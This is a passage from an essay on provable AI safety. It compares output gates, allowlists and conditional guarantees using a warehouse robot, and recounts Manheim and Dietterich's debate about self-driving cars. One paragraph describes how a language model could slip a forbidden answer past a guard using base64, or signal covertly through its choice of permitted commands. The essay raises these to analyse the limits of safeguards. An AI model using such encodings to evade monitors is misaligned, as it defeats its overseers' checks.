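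But somebody still has to judge whether the listed outputs are harmless. Whether "drive forward" is harmless depends on who is in the way, but the robot can't do its job if the list leaves it out. A commenter on David Manheim's post *proveably safe self driving cars* raised this dilemma about output gates for cars, and expected that designers would either have to restrict the outputs so much that the car couldn't drive well, or fail to prove that the permitted outputs were safe. Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part of the proposal, but thought a gate would mostly need to limit the car's speed, which is easy to check.

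Actions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in sequence. A laboratory could order two harmless strands of DNA and join them into a dangerous one, and a gate that examines each order separately would miss this unless it kept a record of earlier orders.

Another commenter pointed out that a language model might hide a forbidden answer in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, so a guard that looks for bad content would have to interpret every such code. Manheim replied that the guard could reject anything it can't interpret. That would make it more like an allowlist. Even then, the choice among permitted outputs can carry a message. A robot with eight permitted commands can convey up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits with each command, or 30 bits with ten, to any machine observing it.

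### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | What it can establish in the warehouse | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive claim | Crate 1 is in C | The record is correct and up to date |
| Conditional guarantee | If nobody enters B during the move, the robot enters no occupied cell | Nothing for the "if" statement to be true; the condition itself for anyone to be safe |
| Assume-guarantee contract | While the gate is locked, the robot hits nobody in the aisle | The gate's maker keeps its side, and no permitted plan can break the gate |
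| Property in every environment | The robot never sets off while its scanner reports something ahead | The robot works as modelled, and the declared inputs are the only ways to affect it |
| Local closure | B is clear for the next 4 seconds | The scan is exhaustive, and nothing reaches B faster than the assumed speed |
| Enforced closure | B stays clear until the robot arrives | The fence and lock hold, the scan misses nobody, and the aisle contains no other hazard |
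| Allowlist | The robot sends its motors only listed commands | The gate works; for safety, the listed commands are harmless in any order and situation |

These guarantees work best together. The scan shows who is in the aisle now, the fence prevents later arrivals, and a limit on commands prevents the robot from ramming the fence. None of them covers the platform unless someone adds it to the model or the robot stays off it.

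### Provable safety modulo assumptions

Manheim's post tried to show that such limited guarantees are useful. It relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed as a standard for every self-driving car. The rules include keeping a safe distance and giving way, and are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident.

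Manheim first wrote that if all cars followed the rules, they would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A critic objected that the road might be slippery, that the software might misread the road's layout, and that real pedestrians don't follow the model's rules. Manheim replied that the formal model does cover pedestrians, for example by requiring a car on a residential street to be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from them, but changed "have" to "cause" in the original sentence. The critic was right about that sentence, because it left out the conditions under which the theorem holds.

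The corrected claim is easier to defend because it guarantees less. Jackson and Zave made a similar change in their zoo example. They couldn't guarantee that everyone who pays gets in, since a police cordon might stop people, so they required only that the machine not prevent entry. For cars, the narrower claim leaves out some of the people one would most like to protect, such as a child who runs into the road and is hit by a car that isn't at fault. Manheim defends it on the grounds that no car can both get anywhere and avoid every person who jumps out in front of it. Manheim also argues that demanding that no damage ever occur leads towards the conclusion that the only safe AI is a "universal dictator" with power over every outcome. Enforced closure does point in that direction, because covering more outcomes requires someone to close off more of the world.

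In the same discussion, Dietterich applied the argument about novelty detection to cars. He wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" because no system can measure its own uncertainty perfectly. A car would also have to predict the behavior of toddlers, kangaroos and people on vehicles not yet invented.

Manheim accepted this as a general statement but denied that it affects the narrow task, and drew a comparison with computer security. Code that is provably free of known technical flaws is worth having, even though it won't stop a fraudster from persuading an employee to reveal a password. Requiring the proof to cover fraud as well would delay work that engineers can finish.

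Dietterich then suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", stating the assumptions explicitly, and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink them. Manheim liked the idea and added "modulo assumptions" to the post's title. They had largely agreed on the logic from the start, and now they agreed on how to describe it. The name fits the proof about queries, since Σ can shrink but can't disappear.

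The shrinkage can be hard to measure. One assumption is weaker than another if the other implies it. "Nobody enters B during the move" is weaker than "nobody enters the building today", so a proof that needs only the former is an improvement. But "the fence holds" and "workers obey the red light" don't imply each other, so they can't be ranked by logic. Engineers would have to compare how often fences break with how often people walk through red lights.

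Assumptions can also become less true after the proof is finished. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) explains that Zave and Jackson count requirements engineering as complete once engineers have found suitable assumptions and a specification that together satisfy the requirements. Dietterich recommends Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats safety as something people have to maintain against disturbances. He adds that the biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover among the people responsible. If the warehouse stops paying someone to inspect the fence and the night shift starts propping the gate open, the robot's certificate will stay the same even though its assumptions may no longer hold.
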